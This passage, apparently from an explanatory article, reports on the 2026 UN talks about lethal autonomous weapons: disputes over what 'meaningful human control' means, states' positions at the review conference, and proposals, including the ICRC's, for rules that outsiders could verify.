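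Outside armed conflict, the choice between a person and software matters more. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC warns that police could end up using autonomous weapons built to attack people, which would probably violate these limits. A soldier may lawfully shoot someone for belonging to the enemy's forces, so a profile can sometimes capture the legally relevant facts. But a police officer has to judge what a particular person is about to do and whether anything short of force would stop them, and no general profile can establish that.

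### Human control in the 2026 text

No treaty yet requires meaningful human control. The UN's government experts adopted a text on 4 September 2026 that comes closest to an agreed standard, but it is not binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said at a meeting transcribed by the UN that the text requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", and that it specifies how people exercise this control.

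If control is only a means of complying with existing law, a government could argue that a weapon that complies on its own needs very little control. The text would then be close to Heller's proposal that people certify a weapon beforehand and leave it unsupervised. People who think a human choice matters in itself would want a separate rule. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026).

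Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move implied that the requirement added something to existing law. But before the final text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that control and human judgement create no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that weapons may still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

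Under Turkey's interpretation, a commander who picks a valley, an hour and a type of vehicle might exercise enough control, even though software picks the individual vehicle. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked during earlier talks whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects a target. A standard that allows indirect control would permit some AI-directed strikes and prohibit others, depending mostly on how narrowly the commander had set the limits.

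The July 2026 draft listed four specific measures for human judgement and control, and the ICRC urged governments to keep that detail. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, also reports that the final text lacks some of the earlier language on human control and protection.

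### Two more years of talks

The experts' text went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to Jurist. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

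The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying the parties had agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this fell short of the binding rules UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted.

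*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia alone, but the United States also resisted a treaty and, according to Jurist, favoured voluntary norms. Russia regards human control as important for obeying the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. That would leave outsiders with no common standard for judging a strike.

Turkey went further than either in one respect, saying in September that the experts' work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument. China supported developing rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain welcomed the experts' text and wanted to build on it, but did not call for a treaty in its statement to the preparatory meeting.

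In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of new rules see gaps in accountability because existing law binds states and individuals, not machines. That argument is weak as it stands, because the law has never bound rifles either, and courts can still punish people who misuse them. The case for new rules is stronger where existing law is unclear, such as on how long a drone may search before its commander's checks become worthless.

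### Rules that outsiders could check

The 2026 proposals would do little to help an outsider establish who or what chose a target. The ICRC says the July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability should help an army work out why its drone hit a van, but the army could keep what it learns to itself. When the chair presented the adopted text, he described a looser requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Turkey also put on record that nothing in the text should require anyone to share source code or training data.

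Additional Protocol I already requires governments to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the broad description of autonomous weapons might extend these reviews to sensors and software that only help find targets. The reviews could produce useful evidence about error rates, but the protocol doesn't require governments to publish them. Gubrud and Altmann propose a scheme in which inspectors could check a record of each human order, but neither the chair's summary nor the ICRC's suggested additions include anything like it.

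The ICRC proposes two other rules that would be easier to check, because they concern what a weapon attacks, not who chose the target. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profiles represent people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An investigator who recovered a drone's software could check its target list against these rules. If the Ukrainian account of the drones in Zaporizhzhia is right, their list included propane tanks, which are not military by nature. Using the drones autonomously against a gas station would then have broken the second rule.
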